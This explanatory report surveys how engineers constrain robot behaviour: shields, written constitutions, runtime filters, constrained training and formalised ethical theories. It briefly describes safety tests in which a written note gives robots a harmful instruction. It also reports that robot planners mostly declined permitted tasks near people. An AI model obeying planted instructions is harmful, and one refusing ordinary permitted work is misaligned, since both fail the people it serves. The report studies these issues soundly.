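Barrier functions also need a condition that engineers can write down in advance. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *LEASH* (2026) that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. An engineer could write an h to keep phones out of bowls of water, but would need another to keep milk away from power strips, and so on.

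### Shields around learned policies

A shield protects people from a policy that the robot has learned by trial and error. The engineers begin with a simplified model that lists the possible states and the states each action can lead to. They mark the forbidden states, then mark any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeat this second step until they find no more. The shield then lets the policy choose among the actions that are sure to keep the robot in unmarked states.

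For example, suppose the corridor is divided into squares and the robot moves 0, 1 or 2 squares at each step, changing its speed by at most 1. The robot is moving at 2, and the patient is standing 3 squares ahead. If it keeps its speed, it will be one square away from her after the next step, which breaks no rule. But it can then slow only to 1, which takes it into her square. The marking procedure finds this in advance, so the shield forbids the robot to keep its speed and makes it slow to 1 immediately.

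A shield can work during training as well as afterwards, which makes trial and error less dangerous. But the model has to include everything that can happen, so it quickly gets large. If the robot and five patients can each be in any of ten places, there are a million combinations. A robot that works from camera images doesn't even start with a list of states.

### Rules in ordinary language

Many new robots depend on large models trained on text and images. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces movements. Often a second, more general model plans the steps and the VLA carries them out. Since both models take in language, engineers can now give a robot its rules in English, which the roboticists of 2009 thought absurd.

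Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call such a list of rules a constitution. They generated rules from imagined accidents instead of writing them by hand. They took a real picture of a home or office and used a model to add a danger, such as a chainsaw on a table. A language model then generated good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A further step merged the rules and removed those that overlapped or conflicted. One finished constitution has 18 rules and another has 306 lines.

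A language model also amended the rules automatically. It looked for a case that broke a rule, wrote an amendment to cover it, and repeated the process until it found no more cases. Applied strictly, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut in a life-saving operation. Under the amendment, the robot should minimise harm. This is sensible, but it turns a prohibition into an instruction to weigh outcomes, which brings the robot closer to a maximising robot.

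To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on the generated images and on injury reports from American hospitals. The benchmark gives a model the constitution, a description of a situation and an instruction, and the model classifies whether the instruction breaks the constitution. The score is how often this classification matches people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. The best constitution scored 84.3%, higher than the human-written ones and than using no constitution. Amending another constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Sermanet and colleagues say the constitutions are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

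The next version of the benchmark tested whether models can account for the limits of a particular robot. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images paired with a constraint. In one pair, the robot must use two arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and may not lift anything heavier, and the model has to point to the objects the robot can lift. The best models of September 2025 named the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They did much worse on the constraints, where violation rates ranged from 38.6% for the best model to 75% for the worst. Errors were most common on what the robot's gripper could hold. Giving the models more time to reason helped.

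Google DeepMind released the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026 with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model halts a humanoid when somebody comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. This feature is useful, but it is not yet a hard constraint. Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also forbids customers from using the model for safety-critical work in healthcare or transport, so the corridor robot could not use it.

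### Testing a filter with written rules

Zhu and colleagues combined rules in ordinary language with a runtime filter, and tested the result on robot arms. In their system, LEASH, the planning model and the filter both read the same written safety policy. The filter is a small, fast model that uses the current camera images to give a safety score between 0 and 1, and allows the action only if the score is above a threshold.

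The filter makes this check at three points. Before planning starts, it reviews the user's instruction and can end the task. It then reviews each action the planner proposes, such as carrying a cup of water over a laptop. During longer movements, it pauses the robot to check again just before the gripper opens or pours, because a release that looked safe at the start may no longer be safe. If the filter rejects an action, the planner must find another or give up.

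The test has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. Some are dangerous from the start, like putting a phone in water. Others become dangerous partway through, as when a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is moving a dumbbell towards it. Some include a written note with a harmful instruction for the robot, and some require the robot to remember that a pan is hot. Zhu and colleagues count potential harm as harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand is a failure even if nobody gets hurt. The table gives the share of simulated runs with harm and the number of runs with harm on the physical arm.

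| Planning model | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, without LEASH | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 6% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 1% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 13% | not tested | not tested |
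| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

With LEASH, every model in the table also completed more tasks safely, so the robots did not become safer by doing less. For the two models that Zhu and colleagues timed, runs took under 2% longer. These results are much better than the text-reading governor's.

The physical tests provide only limited evidence, though, because a robot that did harm in one run in ten would still have about a 25% chance of finishing 13 runs without doing any. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the filter without the written policy, or the policy without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In simulation, the filter blocked only about half of the dangerous instructions, and the planners, which had the same policy, refused the rest. Two weaker planners kept doing harm because they didn't follow the policy or moved the arm clumsily.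 Zhu and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Luna from the physical tests because it moved the arm unpredictably.

On the physical arm, the four best models never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or to hand someone a small knife. They mostly declined the task or never started it. Erring toward caution was right, but a robot that won't work near people is of little use in a hospital.

### Rules imposed in training

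Engineers can also try to train a VLA so that it doesn't propose forbidden actions in the first place. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes the usual formulation, which is to find the policy with the highest reward under a limit on cost:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*

E stands for the expected value, the cost counts unsafe events, and *d* is the limit. The constraint applies to an average over many runs, so it doesn't forbid any single action, although the formula looks like the constrained problem at the start of the section. If each fall adds 1 to the cost and *d* is 0.001 per delivery, a policy under which the robot knocks over one patient in every thousand deliveries satisfies the constraint.

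SafeVLA was an early attempt to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) under constraints. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective and enforces no boundary once the robot is working, so it recommends explicit limits at run time. *ShieldVLA* (2026) similarly argues that penalties on average cost either leave some violations or make the robot too timid, but its own method is also a form of training. A second network learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. Where it can, the training rewards progress on the task, and near the edge of that safe region it rewards getting back to safety. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reports a task success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's and an average reduction in safety cost of 57%, which still leaves the cost above zero.

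Training of this kind is harder for robots than for chatbots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that feedback from physical trials is expensive and risky to collect. SafeDojo avoids some of this expense and risk by using a model that predicts video as a kind of simulator, where the robot can learn about collisions without causing real ones.

### What every constrained robot needs

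Whichever method the engineers choose, the robot must be able to detect the conditions in its rules. Detection can fail even in ordinary places. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports safety tests for robots in public spaces, including one in which a park-cleaning robot's vision system missed the leg of a charcoal grill. The same project included a library robot with both a camera and a bumper. Bumpers detect very little but rarely fail to register contact with a person, and only the bumper served a safety function.

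The robot also needs an adequate model of its own motion. If the model doesn't account for how far the robot slides on a wet floor, the robot can wrongly predict that it will stop in time, and neither a barrier function nor a shield will catch the mistake.

The robot needs a fallback action for when it finds no permitted plan. Cutting the power is a good fallback for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid would fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot at a conveyor belt, with a light curtain that detects anyone who enters. When someone enters, a safety controller signals the robot to stop but leaves the power on. The robot's own software then has to bring it safely to a halt, so people's safety depends on software that cutting the power would have bypassed.

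Finally, someone has to decide whether failing to help counts as a breach. It does under Asimov's First Law, so a hospital robot that stopped whenever it was unsure would break the law each time a patient got worse for lack of medicine. Gerdes and Thornton's rules only forbid the car from starting a collision. The car therefore doesn't have to sacrifice itself in accidents it would otherwise have had no part in, and stopping is usually permitted, but the car could also drive past an injured cyclist without breaking a rule.

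## What do other ethical theories require of the engineer?

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, covers actions with both good and bad effects. Such an action is acceptable if the agent does not intend the bad effect or use it as a means to the good one, and if the good outweighs the bad. A robot that applies the doctrine must therefore represent its own intentions and work out whether one effect of an action brings about another. A maximising robot, which needs the value and probability of each outcome, does not have to do either, nor does a constrained robot, which needs rules whose conditions its sensors can detect.

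In 2017 Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a program that can apply this doctrine and other principles. As Nallur explains, HERA represents actions and consequences as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. It expresses each principle as a logical formula, which it checks against the graph. Someone has to draw the graph by hand, and the robot can't change it when it gets new information.

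### A house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that ran the double-effect test on a re-implementation of HERA. There is a fire, and it is dark. The house can turn on the lights, tell people to evacuate, do both, or do neither. The engineers gave it four facts about cause and effect:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
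- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house tells them to evacuate and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger.

In this example, people's safety is worth +10 and having the lights on is worth −1, because lights use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating people therefore scores +9, and a house that maximises total value would do both.

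The double-effect program also has to check whether the −1 is a means to the +10. It changes one fact in the model, leaves the other causes alone, and works out whether the result still happens. With the lights off, people can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe. The program concludes that a bad effect is causing the good one, and forbids the only plan that would save anybody. (The shortened model that Dennis and Fisher print would fail on intentions too, since it lists the lights being on as something the house intends.)

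The developers had not foreseen this and at first could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on. The −1 then applies to the electricity use. If the program cancels that use in its model, the lights stay on and people still escape, so the electricity use is only a side effect.

This works for the household, but the same move can excuse acts the doctrine is supposed to forbid. Suppose someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two people further along the track. A modeller could separate "his body stops the trolley" from "he dies". If the death were then removed from the model, his body would still stop the trolley, so his death would also count as a side effect.

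*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a test that avoids this. The program removes every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the man, nothing stops the trolley, so the program forbids the push. It allows someone to switch the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, because the switch would save the two people even if the side track were empty. But this test could go wrong in the smart home if the model included the fact that the lights run on electricity.

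In a world described by 39 formulas, the program took 1.1 seconds to simulate the switch and another half-second to check whether the death was a means. It could not handle uncertainty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought it important that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but they left this condition out because it was too hard to formalise.

### Access to intentions

The engineer must also know what the robot intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The doctrine of double effect permits the first car's action and forbids the second's, even though both cars behave the same way.

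Engineers can't determine a robot's intentions from its values alone. Most people place a high value on winning a million dollars, but few intend to do it because they know they probably can't. If a planner works towards an explicit goal, engineers can read its intention from that goal. A robot that only maximises a reward may not have an intention they can read, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider a complete black box impossible to verify. Engineers could ask the robot to report its intentions, but they would have to trust the report. This is a serious obstacle for robots that run on large neural networks.

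Explicit models make it easier to explain a verdict. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) shows how a program can identify the fact that makes a plan impermissible, for example that the plan involves lying.

### Kant's two tests

Under Immanuel Kant's first test, an agent may act only on a maxim that it could want everybody to follow. A maxim is the reasoning behind an action. Suppose a late delivery robot falsely announces that a lift is broken so that people will leave it free. Its maxim might be "When I am late, I will lie to clear the lift." If every robot did this, people would stop believing the announcements and the lie would no longer work.

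To run this test, a robot needs a record of its circumstances, action and purpose, and a model of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In 2006 Thomas Powers suggested three kinds of logic that might work. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, noted that Powers gave no detailed formalisation or program, and regarded the problem as still open.

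Much of the difficulty is deciding what goes into the maxim. A maxim as specific as "When I am robot 12 and it is 3.07 on a Tuesday, I will lie to clear the lift" would hardly damage trust, even if everyone adopted it. The engineers must therefore decide which details are morally relevant before the robot can test a maxim.

Lindner and Bentzen instead built into HERA Kant's second test, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. In their version, anyone treated as a means must also be treated as an end, which requires that at least one goal of the action benefits them and no goal harms them. The engineers must therefore list the robot's goals, the people involved, and which events affect each person.

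The program includes two readings of "treated as a means." The narrower reading covers people affected by something that helps bring about the goal. It permits switching the trolley to the side track, because the death there does not help save the others. The broader reading covers everyone affected by a direct consequence of the action, so it forbids switching.

In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will make Celia happy. The program forbids the gift, even though everyone benefits, because Alice's happiness isn't one of Bob's goals. If the engineers add it to his list of goals, the program permits the gift. Likewise, a hospital robot could ask a visitor to hold the lift only if the visitor's good were among its goals. The engineers could easily add it to the list, but it would be hard to call it a goal if it never changed what the robot did.

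The test also permits Bob not to help a drowning woman, since he isn't using her. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, under which the agent must choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents, though a delivery robot probably doesn't need that duty.

### The cost of following rules

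Following rules usually takes less computation than calculating consequences. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues on how long it takes to check whether a plan is permissible. Checking for forbidden actions or goals takes time proportional to the length of the problem. The utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for all cases. Checks based on avoiding harm fall in between, but are still intractable in the worst case.

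A rule-following robot could be faster still if it stored the right action for every situation and looked it up. But 40 yes-or-no facts about a corridor combine into about a trillion situations, and somebody would have to work out the right action for each. The robot would also have to recognise which situation it was in. Stenseke concludes that simple rules are efficient only because someone has already done the difficult work of learning or reasoning.

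### Weighing duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Each duty is binding unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case. Ross gave no formula for weighing duties, so the engineer has to find another way for a machine to do it. The Andersons named an early program W.D. after Ross, and later used ethicists' judgements of particular cases to work out how duties should be weighed.

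Suppose a patient refuses medicine, and a robot must decide whether to tell the nurse. Telling her protects the patient's health but interferes with his choice. The engineers rate how much is at stake for each duty from 0 to 3 and ask ethicists to judge the first two cases.

| Refused medicine | Health | Choice | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 1 | 2 | Accept the refusal |
| Antibiotic | 2 | 2 | Tell the nurse |
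| Sedative | 2 | 3 | Not yet asked |

If the robot multiplies the ratings by weights *h* for health and *c* for choice, the vitamin verdict requires *h* to be less than 2*c*, and the antibiotic verdict requires *h* to be greater than *c*. In the sedative case, the robot should tell the nurse only if *h* is greater than 1.5*c*. The first two verdicts don't settle whether it is, so the engineers have to ask again.

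Weighing duties differs from maximising expected value, though the two look similar, because a breach of duty can count even if it has no bad effects. Fixed weights also fit Ross's theory imperfectly, since he thought the balance between duties depended on the case. The Andersons' later programs did not need a single weight for each duty because they used inductive logic, which learns general rules from examples. With either method, the machine can only be as good as the ratings and the ethicists, who sometimes disagree.

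### Learning from virtuous people

Engineers could try to build a virtuous robot by showing it how good people behave. Stenseke suggests that the robot could learn to classify new actions from examples that people have labelled courageous or considerate. Or it could use inverse reinforcement learning, which means watching an admirable person and inferring the reward function that would explain their behaviour. The corridor robot, for example, might watch the hospital's best porters.

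The robot would see what the porters do, but not why they do it. The engineers also need a way to choose the porters, and Tolmeijer and colleagues mention a proposal that machines should have different virtues from people anyway.

The number of examples the robot needs depends heavily on how complicated good conduct is. Suppose the robot notices ten yes-or-no features of each encounter, and the right response follows a simple rule such as "slow down if the patient is frail and the floor is wet". By a standard formula in learning theory, about 1,400 random, correctly labelled examples are enough to be 95% sure that the robot errs at most 1% of the time. If the right response may depend on the ten features in any way, the same formula gives about 71,000, largely because rare combinations take many examples to appear.

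No method of learning avoids such assumptions. Stenseke explains this with a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy, which gives eight possible histories. Whatever its method, the program gets every day right in one history, every day wrong in another, and one or two days right in each of the other six. Across all eight, it is right half the time. A robot can learn good conduct only if the conduct has patterns that suit its method.

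Besides using learning, researchers have modelled virtue ethics in the logic behind the double-effect program, as Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) note in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*.

### The machines of 2020

Few of these ideas had been developed far by 2020, when Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each machine by ethical theory and discussed their disagreements. They sent a draft to 45 of the machines' designers, 18 of whom replied. Twelve suggested changes, mostly minor. The final classification has 50 entries, two more than the survey's count of machines.

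| Ethical theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Duties | 15 |
| Consequences (nearly all act utilitarian) | 9 |
| Particularism (judging each case without universal principles) | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |
| A mixture of theories | 12 |
| Left for the user to configure | 4 |
| Unclear | 8 |

Four of the 15 entries under duties are the Andersons' programs, so researchers had taken up the approach somewhat less widely than the table suggests. Of the 12 mixtures, six put duties first, one put consequences first, and five had no fixed order.

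The evidence that the machines worked was weak. By the survey's classification, designers tested 15 entries against the law or the judgements of experts or ordinary people, gave formal proofs for nine, and did both for one. They supported 14 with only a few examples or reasonable-looking results, and reported no evaluation for 11. Only 27% of the machines processed their input automatically. For most of the others, a person had to describe some or all of the situation, and describing the situation is a large part of the problem for a robot in a corridor.

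The law and majority opinion are imperfect standards for evaluating a robot, since the law permits most lies and majorities have approved of slavery. A proof can show that a program follows its theory, but not that the theory is right or that the engineers have described the world correctly. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the smart home evacuates in every fire, by day and by night.

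### Ethics chosen by the user

Some newer systems help people supply the ethics themselves. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a tool in which a user describes a planning problem and picks principles such as privacy or beneficence. A language model then drafts rules for that situation. The user edits the rules, rates the importance of their ethical features from 1 to 5, and checks the resulting code. The tool then shows the plans produced with and without the rules side by side.

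The method turns the rules into penalties on actions, even when a principle sounds like a duty. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the language model successfully generated code 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues admit that their intended users, such as experts in elderly care, are unlikely to understand that code, which makes the final check less reassuring.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) lets the people a robot serves set its priorities. Each user rates from 1 to 5 how much precedence various groups should get. In one example, the robot is urgently taking a mother and her small child to a toilet when an elderly man asks for the pharmacy. Her profile gives 2 to elderly people, 4 to people with small children and 3 to urgent cases, so his claim scores 2 and hers scores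 7 (4 plus 3), and she would refuse to give way. His profile gives 5 to people with small children and 4 to elderly people, so the robot concludes that he would accept her claim and stays with her.

If the robot finds no agreement, it falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Laws and emergencies override the profiles. Reichert and colleagues tested every pair of ten fictional users twice, so that each user interrupted the other once, and the robot matched the expected result in all 90 cases. They had worked out the expected results by hand from the same profiles, so the test shows that the program applies the rankings correctly, but not that real users would accept the outcome. The system also applies each ranking equally to everybody, but that would not stop users from ranking their own group at 5 and everyone else at 1.

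### Being unsure which theory is right

Engineers who can't settle on a theory could spread their confidence over several. The robot would score each action *a* under each theory *T*, and weight the score by the probability that the theory is right:

Score(*a*) = Σ P(*T*) × V*ₜ*(*a*)

Suppose the corridor robot's designers give utilitarianism an 80% chance of being right and give 20% to a theory of duty on which squeezing past a frail patient wrongs her. Under utilitarianism, squeezing past scores −2 and waiting scores −3. Under the theory of duty, squeezing past scores −*k* and waiting scores 0. Weighted by these probabilities, the total is −1.6 − 0.2*k* for squeezing past and −2.4 for waiting, so the robot squeezes past only if *k* is less than 4.

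Neither theory gives a value for *k*. Utilitarianism doesn't count the wrong separately, and the theory of duty doesn't specify how to weigh wrongs against late medicine. If the duty is absolute, *k* is infinite, and the robot waits even if its designers think the theory of duty has only a 1% chance of being correct.

The designers could instead rescale each theory so that its best available action scores 1 and its worst scores 0. If the detour is the worst action for the utilitarian, squeezing past gets a combined score of 0.8 and waiting gets 0.6. But if the robot can also abandon the delivery, which loses 50 units of utility without breaching the duty, the utilitarian scale stretches. Waiting then scores almost as well on that scale as squeezing past, and its combined score rises to 0.98. Adding an option that neither theory would recommend therefore makes the robot wait instead of squeezing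 past.

The engineer can avoid the comparison by having the robot follow the most trusted theory in every case. The robot would then ignore the other theory, even when an act would be gravely wrong under it.

### Requirements compared

| Approach | What engineers supply | Model the robot needs | Computing load | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected value | Values, probabilities and whose good counts | Predictions of outcomes | Intractable in the worst case | Compare predictions with results |
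| Fixed rules | Detectable conditions and a fallback action | The robot's motion and surroundings | Often light, but grows with the model | Try to make the robot break a rule |
| Double effect | Values, prohibitions and intentions | Causes, separating means from side effects | Seconds for a toy case | Pairs of cases that differ only in the means |
| Kant's first test | Maxims with only the relevant details | What happens if everyone acts alike | Unknown without a full program | Reword the maxim and see if the verdict changes |
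| Kant's second test | Goals and the people each event affects | Causes, with effects on each person | Light for small models | Cases where someone is useful but ignored |
| Prima facie duties | Ratings of duties and ethicists' verdicts | Weights or a learned rule | Light once learned | New cases judged by other ethicists |
| Virtue ethics | Many examples of good conduct | A learned policy | Heavy in training, light in use | Situations unlike the examples |
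| User-set priorities | Users' rankings and circumstances | A profile for each user | 1 to 1.6 seconds in simulation | Ask real users about the outcomes |
| Several theories at once | Confidence in each theory and a common scale | The models of every theory included | The combined load of the theories | Change the scale and see if the choice changes |

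## Can a rule be replaced by a very high cost?

A ban on knocking patients over and a very high cost for falls seem equivalent. If they were, engineers would only need maximising robots, and could add any rule by adjusting the cost function. Some philosophers make a similar claim about moral theories. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, explains how to "consequentialise" a theory of duty. Whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under the theory is counted in the ranking of outcomes instead. If the theory forbids breaking promises, an outcome that contains a broken promise ranks lower. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory.

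The corridor robot is a convenient test. Its constrained version rejects any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. Suppose the engineers delete that rule and raise the price of a fall until a maximising robot behaves the same way. Squeezing past costs 1 unit of delay plus the price of a fall multiplied by its probability, and waiting costs 3. The two should cost the same when the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000:

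1 + price × 1/10,000 = 3

The penalty is therefore 20,000. But if the medicine is urgent, so that waiting has a cost of 11 and a detour has a cost of 12, the same calculation gives 100,000. The table shows the highest risk at which the robot would squeeze past.

| Price of a fall | Ordinary medicine | Urgent medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
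| 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| No price, but a rule | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To produce the same decisions as the rule, the cost must equal the delay saved by squeezing past, divided by the risk limit. Since the delay changes from one delivery to the next, no fixed finite cost works for all of them. An infinite cost doesn't work either, because the robot would refuse risks of one in a billion, which the rule permits. The robot may be right to accept more risk when the medicine is urgent, as a utilitarian might argue, but that would be a different rule.

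### Charging for the breach

The engineers can do better by attaching the very high cost to breaking the rule instead of to the fall. They keep the cost of a fall at 1,000 and add a penalty, M, to any action whose risk of a fall is above 1 in 10,000. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, squeezing past now costs 2 + M. The robot waits if M is more than 1, or more than 9 when the medicine is urgent. A penalty of a million is enough in both cases, and in any other where obeying the rule costs less than a million.

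A high cost can replace this rule, provided the engineers know the maximum possible cost of obeying it. The replacement doesn't save them much work, because the robot still has to detect when it is about to break the rule, and somebody still has to choose the limit.

Philosophers can avoid choosing M by ranking outcomes in two stages. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's proposal to give a forbidden act a "lexically prior" negative weight, which means no amount of anything else can make up for it. The corridor robot would then rank every permitted action above every forbidden one, and use cost only to compare actions within each group.

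Brown proves that a moral theory fits a single ranking of outcomes only if it meets three conditions. It must rank outcomes the same way for every agent, and it must leave at least one right action in every situation. Also, if one option is right and another is wrong in some situation, the second must be wrong in every situation where the first is available. The limit of 1 in 10,000 meets this last condition, because an action's risk doesn't depend on what else the robot could do. Some rules that seem sensible fail it. Suppose a robot must choose the quickest action that carries at most twice the risk of its safest option. It can pass quickly (a risk of 3 in 10,000), pass slowly (2 in 10,000) or wait (1 in 10,000). It passes slowly, because passing quickly is three times as risky as waiting. If something blocks the place where it would have waited, passing slowly becomes the safest option,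 so the robot may now pass quickly and does. No fixed ranking of the actions produces both choices.

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* goes further than Brown and argues that even standard Kantian and Aristotelian ethics resist being restated in terms of outcomes. Still, one motive for consequentialising is close to an engineer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* cites Seth Lazar, who restates his theory of duty in this way only so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. He doesn't claim that the restatement explains why an act is wrong.

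### Penalties and multipliers

Engineers who train neural networks often add a requirement to the cost function with a fixed weight. This can reproduce a limit exactly. Suppose a robot would like to travel at 2 metres a second, its cost at speed *v* is (2 − *v*)², and a rule limits it to 1 metre a second. The engineers replace the rule with a charge of *c* for each metre a second. The robot then minimises

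(2 − *v*)² + *cv*

which gives *v* = 2 − *c*/2. With *c* at 2, it travels at exactly 1 metre a second. The weight that does this is called a Lagrange multiplier. If the robot is late and would like to travel at 3 metres a second, the multiplier is 4, and a robot still using the old weight would travel at 2, twice the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that the right weight recovers the constrained solution in convex problems, whose cost functions are shaped like a bowl. Other problems may have no such weight. Their example is to minimise cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin *x* within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. The penalised version gives 90 degrees for any weight below 1, where sin *x* is twice the limit, and 0 degrees for any weight above 1, which obeys the limit but makes cos *x* larger than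 necessary. Robots often face problems that aren't convex. For example, passing a person on the left and passing on the right can both be good plans, while a path between the two would hit the person.

Finding a weight is also laborious. Ramirez and colleagues describe the task of removing at least half of a network's connections without losing more accuracy than necessary. Finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method needed one. They also argue that penalties make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Changing a limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 plainly changes the requirement, but lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. They don't object to penalties for mere preferences, or to the classical kind that applies only when a plan breaks the rule, like the charge M.

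### When the weight is enormous

An engineer who doesn't know the right cost can choose a very high one, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that this works only up to a point. When some costs are orders of magnitude greater than others, the problem can become "poorly conditioned", and the controller may produce rapidly changing or extreme commands.

Suppose a fall costs a billion units. If the robot estimates the risk at 1 in a billion, squeezing past costs 2 and it goes. If the estimate rises to 3 in a billion, squeezing past costs 4 and it waits. No sensor can distinguish these risks, so the robot may start and stop several times a second as its estimates fluctuate. A rule with a limit of 1 in 10,000 also makes the robot switch abruptly, but at a level of risk that it may be able to estimate.

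Huge weights also slow down planning. Many solvers start with a rough plan and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. If the collision term is a million times as steep as the comfort term, the solver has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting and makes almost no progress on comfort. A car's controller has only a fraction of a second to plan, so it may have to act before the plan is finished. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in image-restoration software, where large fixed penalties can dominate the main objective and slow down training.

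Gerdes and Thornton compare the difficulty with Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly failing to believe is so great. A large enough penalty determines the decision, however small its probability. An infinite penalty is worse still, because it leaves a robot with no basis for choosing between actions. A patient might trip over a stationary robot, so even waiting carries a tiny risk of a fall, and every action has an infinite expected cost. Gerdes and Thornton therefore use constraints as long as some plan satisfies them, and very high costs only when none does.

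### When one breach would prevent several

A high penalty and a rule also lead to different actions in the earlier case of the robot that can prevent two falls, caused by other robots, only by knocking over a third patient. If each fall carries a penalty of 1,000 units, the total is 1,000 for intervening and 2,000 for holding back, so the maximising robot knocks the third patient over. Raising the penalty to a million units per fall makes the totals 1 million and 2 million, which strengthens the case for knocking her over. The constrained robot holds back, and the other two patients fall.

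The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in 1974. He used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for a theory that treats violations of rights as bad outcomes to be minimised. Under such a theory, a person should kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop somebody else from killing two, whereas a side constraint forbids the killing even then.

An engineer can imitate a side constraint by adding an extra penalty for falls that the robot causes. To stop the robot from knocking one patient over, the penalty must exceed 1,000 units if doing so would prevent two falls, and 49,000 if it would prevent fifty. Brown argues that such a theory is no longer consequentialist, since it gives each agent something different to maximise. That classification doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, because a cost function can easily include a variable for who caused a fall.

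The extra penalty for falls the robot causes may not stop it from knocking someone over if it would otherwise cause several falls itself. Suppose its brakes are wearing out, and it can reach the repair bay in time only by knocking over one patient. If it doesn't get there, it will knock over two patients tomorrow. The extra penalty applies to all of these falls, so two falls still carry a larger total penalty than one, and the robot knocks over the patient today. A runtime filter that checks only the next action would block this. To imitate the filter, the engineers would have to apply the extra penalty only to falls caused by the robot's present action.

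### Is the constraint irrational?

Many philosophers find side constraints paradoxical. If it is so bad for a robot to knock a patient over, it seems odd to forbid the robot from doing so when that is the only way to reduce the number of such falls. Philippa Foot thought consequentialism owed its appeal to the simple idea that nobody could be right to want the worse of two outcomes.

One reply is that agents have a special responsibility for their own actions. On this view, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Christopher Howard objects that this makes the constraint look self-indulgent, as if Abe mainly wanted to avoid doing wrong himself. Howard prefers to appeal to the victim's value as a person, which rules out treating them as a mere means to helping others. A consequentialiser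 can accept this too, by saying that respect for the victim makes it correct for the agent to prefer not harming them.

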